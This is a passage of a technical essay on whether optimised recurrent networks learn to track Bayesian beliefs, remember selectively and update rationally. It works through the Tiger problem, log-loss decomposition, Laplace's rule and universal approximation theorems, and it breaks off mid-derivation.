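# Whether optimised recurrent networks converge on tracking beliefs, selective memory and rational updating

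## Recurrent networks, beliefs and what convergence would mean

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. At every step it computes a new state from the previous state and the new input, so earlier inputs can affect its output only through the state. Engineers use such networks for agents that see only part of their surroundings. For example, a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike cannot choose its turns well from its current camera image alone. It also needs some information about where it has been.

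Probability theory has a standard account of what that trace should be. An ideal agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. The designers of an ordinary recurrent network don't program this rule into it. They choose an architecture and a reward, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until the reward is high. Does a flexible enough network, trained thoroughly enough, learn to update its state so that it tracks probabilities, keeps the useful parts of the past, drops the rest and weighs new evidence correctly, or can it get the same reward with a cruder method? If it does learn to update this way, one could predict much of a trained agent's behaviour from its training tasks, without examining the network's internals.

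### The network and its training

Write $h_t$ for the state vector after step $t$ and $x_t$ for the input at that step, which for an agent usually contains its last action and the new observation. Two learned functions, with weights $\theta$, make up the network:

$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g_\theta(h_t).$$

The function $u_\theta$ is the state update and $g_\theta$ is the readout. The output $y_t$ may be a probability distribution over the next observation, a probability for each available action, or an estimate of each action's value, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. (Much of the literature calls $h_t$ the network's "hidden state". The hidden state of a task is something else: the fact about the world that the agent cannot see.)

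Training changes the weights slowly, over thousands or millions of episodes. Within an episode the weights are fixed and only the state $h_t$ changes, starting from the same value each time. This allows the state update to be a learning procedure itself. Suppose every episode uses a new coin with an unknown bias, and the network has to predict each toss. The weights cannot encode the bias of a coin the network has not yet seen, so a network that predicts well must infer the bias from the tosses so far and keep what it needs in $h_t$. Training one network on many tasks so that it adapts to each through its state, rather than through weight changes, is called memory-based meta-learning.

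In the plainest recurrent network, the update multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each number into a fixed range. It rewrites every number at every step, so a fact from a hundred steps back has to survive a hundred rewritings. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), from 1997, eases this with gates: numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from its input and its previous state. In the form now in common use, a memory cell $c_t$, which is part of the network's state, follows

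$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\tilde{c}_t$ is candidate new content, $f_t$ is the forget gate and $i_t$ is the input gate. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged. With the forget gate at 0 and the input gate at 1, it replaces the old content with the new, and with both at 1 it adds the new to the old. A third gate controls how much of the cell reaches the readout. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014, uses a single gate to balance old and new content, so admitting a larger share of the new removes an equal share of the old. Both designs have gates suited to selective memory, but this doesn't guarantee that training will set them to keep the right information.

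To train the weights, one runs the network for $T$ steps and treats the run as a single deep network with $T$ layers that share their weights. A loss $\ell_t$ measures the error at each step, and the chain rule carries the gradient of that loss back through the sequence of states. This is backpropagation through time. For the weights of the state update, the gradient is

$$\frac{d\ell_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta},$$

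where the last factor is the direct effect of the weights on $h_k$, with $h_{k-1}$ held fixed. The product in the middle is the part to look at. If an observation at step 3 matters only at step 50, the error at step 50 can change how the network stores that observation only through 47 factors multiplied together, and if most of these shrink the signal, almost nothing arrives. Along the memory cell of an LSTM each factor is roughly the forget gate, so a gate near 1 lets the signal through.

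The loss can come from prediction or from reward. For prediction, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to whatever came next. Reward supplies no right answer at each step, so training has to build a target. In Q-learning the readout estimates a value $Q$ for each action, and training nudges the estimate for the action taken towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a'),$$

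the reward just received plus the best value estimated for the next step, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Policy-gradient methods instead raise the probability of each action in proportion to an estimate of the reward that follows it. The difference between the two kinds of loss matters for everything below. Prediction loss depends on every probability that the network puts out. Reward depends only on what the agent does, and two quite different sets of probabilities can lead to the same action.

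### Histories, hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of acting on partial information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented its theory, which came from operations research, to readers in artificial intelligence. A POMDP has hidden states $s$, actions $a$ and observations $o$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on reaching $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Observations generally lack this property because the same observation can follow from very different pasts. To maximise reward, an agent therefore generally has to use its history $H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots,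 o_t)$, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode.

Histories grow without limit. The belief state does not: it is the probability distribution over the hidden state given the history, $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid H_t)$, with one number for each possible hidden state. An agent that knows the model can also update it without going back over the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

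$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum predicts the probability of each new state from the old belief and the dynamics of the world. The factor $O$ then reweights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four squares. The third square holds a goal that the agent can recognise, and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability one third on each of those three. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, with walls at both ends. After the agent moves east and sees no goal, its belief over the four squares is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After it moves east again and still sees no goal, its belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent can now be fairly confident that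 it is in the last square, even though that square looks the same as the first two, because a successful move from the second square would have brought it to the goal.

The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history: a summary that loses nothing needed for a stated purpose. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Karl Åström's 1965 paper on optimal control under incomplete state estimation with establishing that the belief suffices for optimal action. For control the idea has a compact definition, which Lambrechts (2023), in *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*, states as follows. Let $J$ be the expected total reward of a policy, and let $\sigma$ be any function that summarises histories. Then $\sigma$ is sufficient for optimal control if

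$$\max_{g} J(g \circ \sigma) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi),$$

where $g$ ranges over policies that read only the summary and $\pi$ over policies that read the whole history.

A single best guess about the hidden state generally fails this test. A robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor may do best to look for a sign on the wall, but the guess "probably the fourth floor" gives it no reason to look. The full belief, however, can contain more information than an agent needs to act well. Lambrechts's thesis also credits Charlotte Striebel with showing in 1965 that statistics other than the belief can suffice for optimal control. So claiming that the network must keep a sufficient statistic is different from claiming that it must keep the belief, and much of the dispute is about this difference.

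The network and the ideal agent do share an outer form. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, put the two updates side by side:

$$h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The Bayes update $f$ and the network's update $u_\theta$ each take the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. This makes $f$ a natural candidate for what $u_\theta$ might become under training. Training may not produce it, though, because computing $f$ requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which the network does not have. For its state to track the belief, the weights have to capture the effect of these probabilities through training on experience.

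### The Tiger problem, worked through

One problem in the 1998 paper is small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85 and the wrong one otherwise. The tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door, and then the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

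Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the Bayes update drops out, and after a sound from the left

$$b' = \frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b)}.$$

Starting from 0.5, one such sound raises the belief to 0.85, and a second raises it to $0.7225/0.745$, or about 0.970. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to exactly 0.5.

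The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$. A sound from the left multiplies the odds by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$ and a sound from the right divides them by the same number. In logarithms that is adding or subtracting about 1.73:

| Sounds heard | Left minus right | Log-odds | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| left | 1 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
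| left, left | 2 | 3.47 | 0.970 |
| left, right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| left, left, left | 3 | 5.20 | 0.995 |
| left, left, right | 1 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

A single running count, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, is therefore enough to determine the belief. The order of the sounds and their total number don't matter. Twenty listens can produce more than a million different histories but only 21 different beliefs.

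One memory cell of an LSTM could store this count. While the agent listens, the forget gate stays near 1, and the cell adds a fixed amount for a left sound and subtracts the same amount for a right one. When a door opens, the forget gate drops to near 0, erasing the count. The readout rescales the cell's value and applies the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-L})$ to get the belief. One could set such weights by hand, but that settles less than it might seem to, because the example is an easy one. If the tiger could change doors between sounds, plain addition would no longer give the right belief, and these rewards require only part of the count.

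### What would count as convergence

"Convergence" here means that networks come to track beliefs, remember selectively and update rationally as they become more flexible and their training more thorough. Each of these properties needs a definition that lets an experiment check whether a network has it.

Belief-tracking means that a single function recovers the belief from the network's state for every history, so that $b_t \approx \phi(h_t)$. Researchers test for it by training a separate model, a decoder, to read the belief from the state on some episodes and measuring its error on others. But the belief is a function of the history, so a powerful enough decoder could also recover it from a state that simply stored the raw history. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, suspect that even untrained recurrent networks come close to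 storing the history, because high-dimensional random dynamics tend to produce a different sequence of states for each input history. A convincing result therefore needs either an untrained network for comparison or a decoder too simple to do the inference itself.

A network has selective memory if its state $h_t$ carries more information about a past event when that information is more valuable for later reward, and loses it once the event stops mattering. An experimenter can test for this by planting facts of differing usefulness in an episode and measuring which ones the state retains. Lambrechts and colleagues, for instance, added hidden variables to their tasks that drift at random and never affect the reward. In Tiger, a selective network would keep at most the net count of the sounds, lose their order, and clear the count once a door opens.

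A network updates rationally if, after each observation, its predictions move by the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, given the history and the prior implied by the distribution of training tasks. In Tiger, each sound should shift the log-odds by 1.73, regardless of the order of the sounds or the starting point. If the network outputs actions instead of probabilities, its choices and rewards have to be compared with those of a Bayes-optimal agent, which achieves the highest expected reward possible when tasks come from a given distribution. "Rational" is relative to that distribution, so an agent can update flawlessly from a prior that fits its training tasks and still do badly where that prior is wrong.

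A network can have some of these properties without the others. A network that gave extra weight to recent sounds would not update rationally, even if a decoder could recover an accurate count from its state. One that remembered every detail of every episode would lack selective memory, though it might track beliefs and respond to evidence perfectly.

Even a perfect match in outputs leaves open how a network arrives at them. For a comparison of internal computation, Mikulik and colleagues borrow the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. With its weights fixed, a recurrent network is a state machine: it has states, a rule for moving between them on each input, and a rule for producing outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent is a state machine too, and its states are sufficient statistics. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ maps the states of $N$ to states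 of $M$ in such a way that outputs agree and transitions commute:

$$\phi\big(u_N(h, x)\big) = u_M\big(\phi(h), x\big).$$

Updating in $N$ and then translating to $M$ gives the same state as translating first and then updating in $M$. The two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

The direction of the mapping between network states and Bayesian states matters. For the coin with an unknown bias, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same counts, so they bring a Bayes-optimal predictor to the same state, but a trained network may hold them in two different states. A function from network states to Bayesian states can merge the two, but no function can run the other way, since it would have to send one state to two places. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the training objective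 does not force a network to use the smaller set of states, and that in practice networks often don't. Suppose a network recorded the entire history and did all of its inference in the readout. If its outputs were optimal, the Bayes-optimal agent would simulate it, because each history can be translated into its counts. So a successful mapping from network to Bayesian agent adds little to a match in behaviour unless one also shows that the network's state is compact. A mapping in the opposite direction is much harder to get by accident.

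### Four conditions, and who doubts which

The expectation that training yields these properties needs four things to be true.

1. The highest-reward solution has the properties. If a cruder summary earns exactly as much, nothing in the reward favours the belief over it.
2. The function class contains such a solution. The function class is the set of state updates and readouts that an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights.
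3. Training finds it. That good weights exist does not mean that gradient descent reaches them from a random start in the time available.
4. The properties persist on inputs unlike the training data.

Training is harder to trust with reward than with prediction. A predictor of coin tosses gets examples from the right distribution from the start. As Ortega and colleagues explain, an agent would need the optimal policy to generate the right examples, and that policy isn't available in advance, so training has to improve the policy while learning from the data it produces. An agent that stops listening early in training will see very few of the histories from which it could learn the value of listening.

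A proof about the optimum is of little help in predicting how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs. Ortega and colleagues note that when an input and a memory state never occurred together in training, the accuracy of the next transition depends on how well the network generalises, and they highlight the case of sequences longer than those in training. A network trained on sequences of ten Tiger sounds might count correctly to ten and then saturate, without losing any training reward.

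If the first three conditions held exactly, the properties would follow on the training distribution almost by definition. Mikulik and colleagues make the part about optimal behaviour conditional in this way. They say the result is Bayes-optimal if the search space contains optimal policies and training converges to them, but that one or both assumptions may fail in more complex cases. Real training satisfies such conditions only approximately, and this guarantees less than it seems to. A network within one per cent of the best possible reward may still have badly wrong probabilities in situations that are rare or where the mistake barely reduces reward.

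The main positions differ over which of these conditions to trust. Ortega and colleagues argue for convergence, claiming that fully optimised meta-learners behave near-optimally because their memory dynamics track the sufficient statistics of Bayesian inference. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst defend a narrower claim, that networks trained on value come to encode the part of the belief that is relevant to optimal control. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a small finite controller sometimes acts optimally with no explicit belief, which could support a more deflationary view, that reward selects good action and anything belief-like in the state is optional. According to theoretical work on computation, there are also some belief updates that common architectures cannot compute. In *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues argue that reward alone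 may be too weak a training signal to form a good belief state, so they add a loss that trains the agent's memory to predict the true state of the environment. Even someone who accepts every claim about the training distribution can doubt that the learned update stays rational once the tasks change.

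## The case that full optimisation yields Bayesian updating

The case for convergence is strongest on the first of the four conditions. For prediction, there is a proof that only the Bayesian answer attains the lowest possible loss. Ortega and colleagues start from how an experimenter generates the training data, so they need to assume very little about the network's inner workings.

### From log loss to Bayes' rule

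Each training episode begins with a random draw of a task $\tau$ from some distribution $p(\tau)$. The task then produces observations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with probability $P(x_{1:T} \mid \tau)$, and the network predicts each one from those before it. The network never sees $\tau$. The sequences it does see therefore arrive with a probability averaged over tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:T}) = \int P(x_{1:T} \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

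Dividing the probability of the first $t$ observations by that of the first $t-1$ gives the probability of the next observation:

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \int P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, d\tau, \qquad p(\tau \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{<t} \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)}{\xi(x_{<t})}.$$

The right-hand equation is Bayes' rule, with the training distribution as the prior. The left-hand equation gives the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by how probable it is given the observations.

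Nobody has to calculate any of this during training. Suppose the tasks are coins, each with a probability of heads $\beta$ that the experimenter draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among the episodes that begin with heads, where $\beta$ has density $2\beta$, so the second toss is heads in $\int_0^1 \beta \cdot 2\beta \, d\beta = 2/3$ of these episodes. A network therefore only has to learn how often heads follows heads to make the Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered". *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) still relies on this idea, describing the log loss as converting a typically intractable Bayesian calculation into an optimisation problem.

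Let $q_\theta(x \mid x_{<t})$ be the network's prediction. After a given history, its expected log loss on the next observation splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x \xi(x \mid x_{<t}) \ln q_\theta(x \mid x_{<t}) = \underbrace{-\sum_x \xi \ln \xi}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \xi \ln \frac{\xi}{q_\theta}}_{\text{divergence } D(\xi \,\|\, q_\theta)}.$$

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor, and the weights have no effect on it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. To see this, use $\ln z \le z - 1$ with $z = q_\theta/\xi$, which gives $D \ge 1 - \sum_x q_\theta \ge 0$, where the sum runs over the outcomes that can occur. Equality requires $q_\theta = \xi$ for every outcome. Averaging over histories and adding up the steps,

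$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(\xi) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim \xi}\Big[ D\big(\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the whole sequence. Every history contributes its own divergence, weighted by its probability. If the network can represent the Bayesian predictions at all, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when the network makes them after every history that has positive probability.

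For the uniform coins, the ideal predictor's expected loss on the first toss is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). On the second toss it is 0.637, because the first toss gives some information about the coin's bias. A network that still predicts one half has an expected loss of 0.693 again, and the difference of 0.057 is the divergence. Over a long episode, the ideal predictor's loss per toss falls towards 0.5, the average loss of a predictor that knows the bias. A network without memory stays at 0.693, so remembering earlier tosses would lower its loss.

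The identity also holds for imperfect networks, because any loss above the minimum equals the average divergence from the Bayesian predictions. The argument doesn't require log loss, either. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that the best predictor for squared error is the posterior mean, and calls the distance between that predictor and a trained model the "Bayes Gap".

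These are averages over tasks, but with a discrete set of tasks one can also bound the loss on a single sequence. The mixture $\xi$ contains every task with weight $p(\tau)$, so $\xi(x_{1:T}) \ge p(\tau)P(x_{1:T} \mid \tau)$, and taking logarithms

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:T}) \le -\ln P(x_{1:T} \mid \tau) + \ln \frac{1}{p(\tau)}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the Bayesian predictor's total log loss is at most 6.9 nats higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, however long the sequence is. A network that reached the optimum would meet the same bound on sequences up to the training length.

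### A coin with two counts

Suppose the network has seen $s$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias. The likelihood is $\beta^s(1-\beta)^{n-s}$ whatever the order of the tosses, so the optimal probability of heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \beta^{s+1}(1-\beta)^{n-s}\,d\beta}{\int_0^1 \beta^{s}(1-\beta)^{n-s}\,d\beta} = \frac{(s+1)!\,(n-s)!}{(n+2)!}\cdot\frac{(n+1)!}{s!\,(n-s)!} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

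This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 20 heads in 20 tosses, it gives a probability of 21/22, or about 0.955, that the next toss is heads. The raw frequency is 1, and a predictor that used it would have an infinite loss at the first tails.

The 0.955 comes from the way the experimenter chose the coins, and a different choice would make a different answer optimal. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, draw biases from a distribution with more weight near 0 and 1. For those coins the optimal prediction is $(s+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, a formula known as the KT estimator:

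| Tosses so far | Uniform biases | Biases weighted towards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 head | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 2 heads | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 14 heads, 6 tails | 0.682 | 0.690 |
| 20 heads | 0.955 | 0.976 |

The counts are the same in both columns, so networks trained on the two kinds of coin could use the same state update and differ only in the readout.

### Reward in place of prediction

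For an agent, let $\pi$ be a policy that chooses actions from the history. Its expected total reward over the training tasks is

$$J(\pi) = \int p(\tau)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \tau, \pi\Big]\, d\tau.$$

The policy that maximises $J$ is Bayes-optimal for the prior $p(\tau)$ by definition. What needs showing is where Bayes' rule enters. Treat the reward as part of the observation, and let $V(H)$ be the highest expected reward still obtainable after history $H$. Then

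$$V(H) = \max_a \sum_o \xi(o \mid H, a)\,\big[\,r(o) + V(Hao)\,\big],$$

where $Hao$ is the history extended by the action and the observation. The probability $\xi(o \mid H,a)$ is again an average over tasks with posterior weights. The agent's own earlier choices do not distort these weights, since it chose every action from the history alone, without access to $\tau$, and so the probabilities of its actions cancel from Bayes' rule.

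This recursion produces exploration without any bonus for curiosity. Take a slot machine that pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55, and a second machine whose probability of paying 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With one pull left, the agent should use the first machine, because its expected payout of 0.55 is higher than the second machine's 0.5. With two pulls left, it should try the second. If that machine pays, its probability of paying again rises to 2/3 and the agent stays with it. If it doesn't, the agent switches to the first. The expected total is $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$, against 1.10 for using the first machine twice. A reward-trained network that doesn't try the second machine first has therefore not maximised expected reward.

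Mikulik and colleagues tested the convergence claim experimentally. A conference reviewer of their paper thought convergence was unsurprising if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. The reviewer also pointed out that drawing a task is a random first step in one large POMDP. This strengthens the link to belief states, because the unknown task becomes part of the hidden state and the posterior over tasks becomes part of the belief.

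### Why the state must summarise the past

The log-loss derivation doesn't depend on recurrence. It also applies to a transformer, which uses the whole input at each step instead of compressing the past into one state vector. A recurrent network has less freedom because all its later predictions have to come from $h_t$ and the inputs still to arrive.

Suppose such a network predicts optimally, and two histories take it to the same state. The same further inputs then take it through the same states, so it makes the same predictions in both cases. Since those predictions are optimal, the two histories must have the same Bayesian predictions for every continuation that could follow both of them within the training length. The state is therefore a sufficient statistic for predicting the rest of the episode.

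This is a stronger requirement than getting the next prediction right. After one head and one tail the optimal prediction is 0.5, and after ten of each it is also 0.5. One more head should raise the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.522. In general each toss moves the prediction by

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + \frac{x - \text{old}}{n+3},$$

with $x = 1$ for heads and 0 for tails. A state that held only the current prediction would lack $n$, and the network couldn't tell how far to move.

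For the coin, the optimal predictions for arbitrarily long futures determine the whole belief about the bias. The probability that the next $k$ tosses all land heads is the average of $\beta^k$ under the current belief, which is that belief's $k$-th moment, and the full list of moments determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. So a state sufficient for these predictions contains the belief in some form. This is about as close as the prediction argument comes to showing that the network must track beliefs. The argument covers only facts that affect later observations. For example, the state need not contain any information about the year the coin was minted if the year has no bearing on the tosses.

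Genewein and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that no memoryless model, however expressive, can in general match the Bayesian mixture, and they extend the argument to stationary models that look back a fixed number of steps. They don't prove that the memory has to be compact, and using fewer states doesn't in itself lower the loss. Training might still favour a compact memory of counts, because many sequences share each count, as with the sounds in Tiger. A network that treats those sequences alike can improve its predictions for all of them from any one, instead of having to learn each separately.

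*The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the further step of equating memory and belief. Its author looks for a compression of the history that loses no information about the world and that the agent can compute from its previous memory and the new observation alone. The belief qualifies, and it is also a minimal sufficient statistic for the state of the world, meaning that the agent could forget nothing more without losing information about that state. The author concludes that the agent's memory $M_t$ should simply be its belief:

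$$M_t = B_t.$$

This is a claim about how an agent should maintain its memory, and the post doesn't describe a training process that would produce such an agent. A commenter raised the related problem that the agent doesn't have the probabilities the update requires. The author replied that the designer builds them into the update rule. The engineers of a Mars rover know the planet's gravity in advance and can design for it, while the rover has to measure the wind and store the result. In memory-based meta-learning, the training distribution takes the place of the engineers, and the weights can absorb whatever all the tasks have in common.

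Another commenter stressed the role of the prior with an example in which someone draws three red jellybeans in a row from each of three bowls. If the bowl began with ten red and ten white beans, the probability that the next is red is 7/17. If a monkey filled the bowl by tossing in each colour with even odds, the probability is still 1/2. If the proportion is unknown, the probability is 4/5, which is Laplace's rule with $s = n = 3$. The author agreed that no single prior is justifiable, but held that the prior and the observations together determine a unique belief. Training on a distribution of tasks supplies that prior, whether or not it is a good one.

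The most damaging comment is that the post doesn't establish when the information can be compressed to a sensible size. Two counts are enough for a coin with a fixed bias, but the coins in the 2023 paper by Genewein and colleagues change their bias at unannounced times, so an exact predictor must average over the possible ways to divide the sequence into segments. The paper's exact algorithm for one distribution of switching times needs memory proportional to the length of the sequence, while a cleverer algorithm for another distribution needs far less. An LSTM trained on sequences with the second distribution matched the exact predictor's total error over 256 tosses, so in that case the optimum was reachable in practice even though the sufficient statistic had no obvious compact form.

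### Whether a recurrent network can represent the update

Defenders of convergence can appeal to universal approximation theorems. These theorems guarantee that, for any target in some class and any error tolerance, some network of a given kind approximates the target within that tolerance. The conditions on the class vary a good deal between theorems.

Bishop and Bonilla (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters*, prove that if the episode has a fixed maximum length $T$, some recurrent network approximates the optimal estimate of a hidden quantity as closely as one likes, on average over the $T$ steps. The result requires little more than finite variance. The quantities involved may be unbounded, and the dynamics can be almost anything. The proof builds a network whose first layer copies each new observation into a record of all the observations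 so far. Ordinary feedforward layers then compute the estimate from that record. This shows that a recurrent network can produce the right outputs, but it is awkward support for convergence, because the network in the proof stores the raw history, does all of its inference afterwards, and has to grow with $T$.

Theorems for unlimited time ask for more. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, consider plain recurrent networks with a linear readout. (This is Juan-Pablo Ortega, whereas Pedro Ortega wrote the meta-learning paper.) They prove that such networks can approximate a rule for turning input sequences into output sequences, with one error bound for all time, under these conditions:

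- The inputs stay within a fixed bounded range.
- Each output depends only on present and past inputs, through a rule that does not change over time.
- The rule has fading memory: if two input sequences agree closely in the recent past, the outputs are close, even when the distant pasts differ greatly.
- The network may have as many units as the tolerance demands.

*Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) repeats the conditions and adds that the approximating network can itself have fading memory. Fading memory is a standard assumption in the field. According to *Fading memory and the convolution theorem* (2024), approximation results for recurrent networks first assumed finite memory and later fading memory.

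The coin predictor doesn't have fading memory. Two sequences of 1,000 tosses can end in the same ten tosses, five of them heads, after 990 heads in one sequence and 990 tails in the other. Laplace's rule then gives the probability that the next toss is heads as 996/1002, or 0.994, for the first and 6/1002, or 0.006, for the second. However long the shared ending is, a long enough earlier part produces a gap this large. The same is true of an agent that reads a colour on a card and must name it after a delay of any length, since two histories can agree for the last million steps and still require different answers.

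Old evidence matters less over time if the world keeps changing, as when someone replaces the coin every so often, but not if the evidence concerns something permanent. In memory-based meta-learning, the standard example of the convergence argument, the task usually stays the same for the whole episode. The infinite-time theorem therefore does not apply, and the argument has to rely on the finite-horizon theorem.

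A second theorem by Bishop and Bonilla comes closer to supporting the convergence position. The network feeds its own approximate summary back into itself, as a Bayesian update does, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. The theorem requires the observations to be stationary, meaning that their statistics do not drift over time, and the exact update to be contracting. An update is contracting if, when it is run from two different starting summaries on the same observations, the gap between them eventually shrinks exponentially on average. Coin counts do not contract, because a predictor that starts with five extra heads in its count keeps them for ever. When the update does contract, each error the network makes matters less over time, and the accumulated error stays bounded. The bound in the proof also includes a term for the starting summary that a more accurate single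 step does not reduce, so the argument is more convincing late in a sequence than at its beginning. In an example that meets the conditions, Bishop and Bonilla trained a network with two hidden layers of seven units on sequences of 20 steps and ran it for 2,000. It estimated a slowly varying signal better than a standard simulation method with 1,000 samples.

Wang, Li and Li (2023) give a reason to doubt that fading memory is an artefact of the proofs. Arguing in the opposite direction, they prove in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that any input-output relationship that nonlinear recurrent networks can approximate stably must have memory that decays exponentially. For linear networks, *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that approximation gets harder as the target's memory decays more slowly. Gates help in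 practice, but the logistic function that computes a forget gate never quite reaches 1. With no new input, a cell with its forget gate at 0.99 retains less than one per cent of its content after 500 steps, while a cell at 0.999 retains about 61 per cent. A gate close enough to 1 is therefore sufficient for an episode of known length, but it is harder to establish what a network of fixed size and precision can do beyond that.

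### What the optimum leaves open

The minimum loss determines a network's predictions but not how it represents them internally. A sufficient internal state must distinguish histories that need different predictions, but a network predicting coin tosses can meet this requirement by storing every toss or by keeping only the counts of heads and tails. Training on reward constrains the internal state even less, because only the network's actions affect the reward.

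Histories of probability zero do not contribute to the loss, so even a perfect training loss does not guarantee correct predictions on sequences longer than those in training. In the reward version, whether a history occurs depends partly on the policy, so the optimum also does not determine what an agent would do after an action it never takes. Errors on very rare histories barely affect the loss. If a history has a probability of one in a million and the network's prediction there is off by 5 nats, the expected loss rises by only 0.000005 nats.

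An ideal Bayesian predictor has no defined response to inputs of probability zero, but a trained network still responds to them. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searched for a short opening input that would make them predict a coin with bias 0.2. The best six vectors of unrestricted numbers, which correspond to no toss, worked better than the best sequence of six real heads and tails, a result that Bayesian theory could not have predicted. The theory did correctly predict that no opening input would make the networks predict optimally for an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, because updating from a uniform prior on coin tosses never yields a belief with two separate peaks. The Bayesian description was thus partly accurate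 outside its strict domain, but how far this would be true in other tasks is an empirical question.

The argument also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues themselves call a "very strong assumption". Newer theory states this assumption more explicitly but does not remove it. *Learning to Infer* (2026) bounds the error of a network trained to identify which of several candidate models produced a data set. Up to logarithmic factors, one part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training tasks. The other part, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, is the gap between the loss the optimiser reached and the best loss, and the theorem takes it as given. The guarantee also holds only on average over the training tasks.

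## The case that reward selects less than a full belief

Even if the optimiser reaches the best possible loss and the architecture can compute the update the task requires, a network trained on reward needs only to act as well as a Bayesian would. How much less this requires than a full belief depends on the task, and in Tiger one can work it out exactly.

### How long to listen in Tiger

As before, each sound costs 1 point and is correct with probability 0.85, the good door pays 10 and the tiger's door costs 100. Take an agent that listens until the left and right sounds differ by $k$ and then opens the door that the evidence favours. The best policy has this form, because the belief depends only on the net count and every further sound costs the same. The probability that the agent opens the good door is

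$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + (0.15/0.85)^k}.$$

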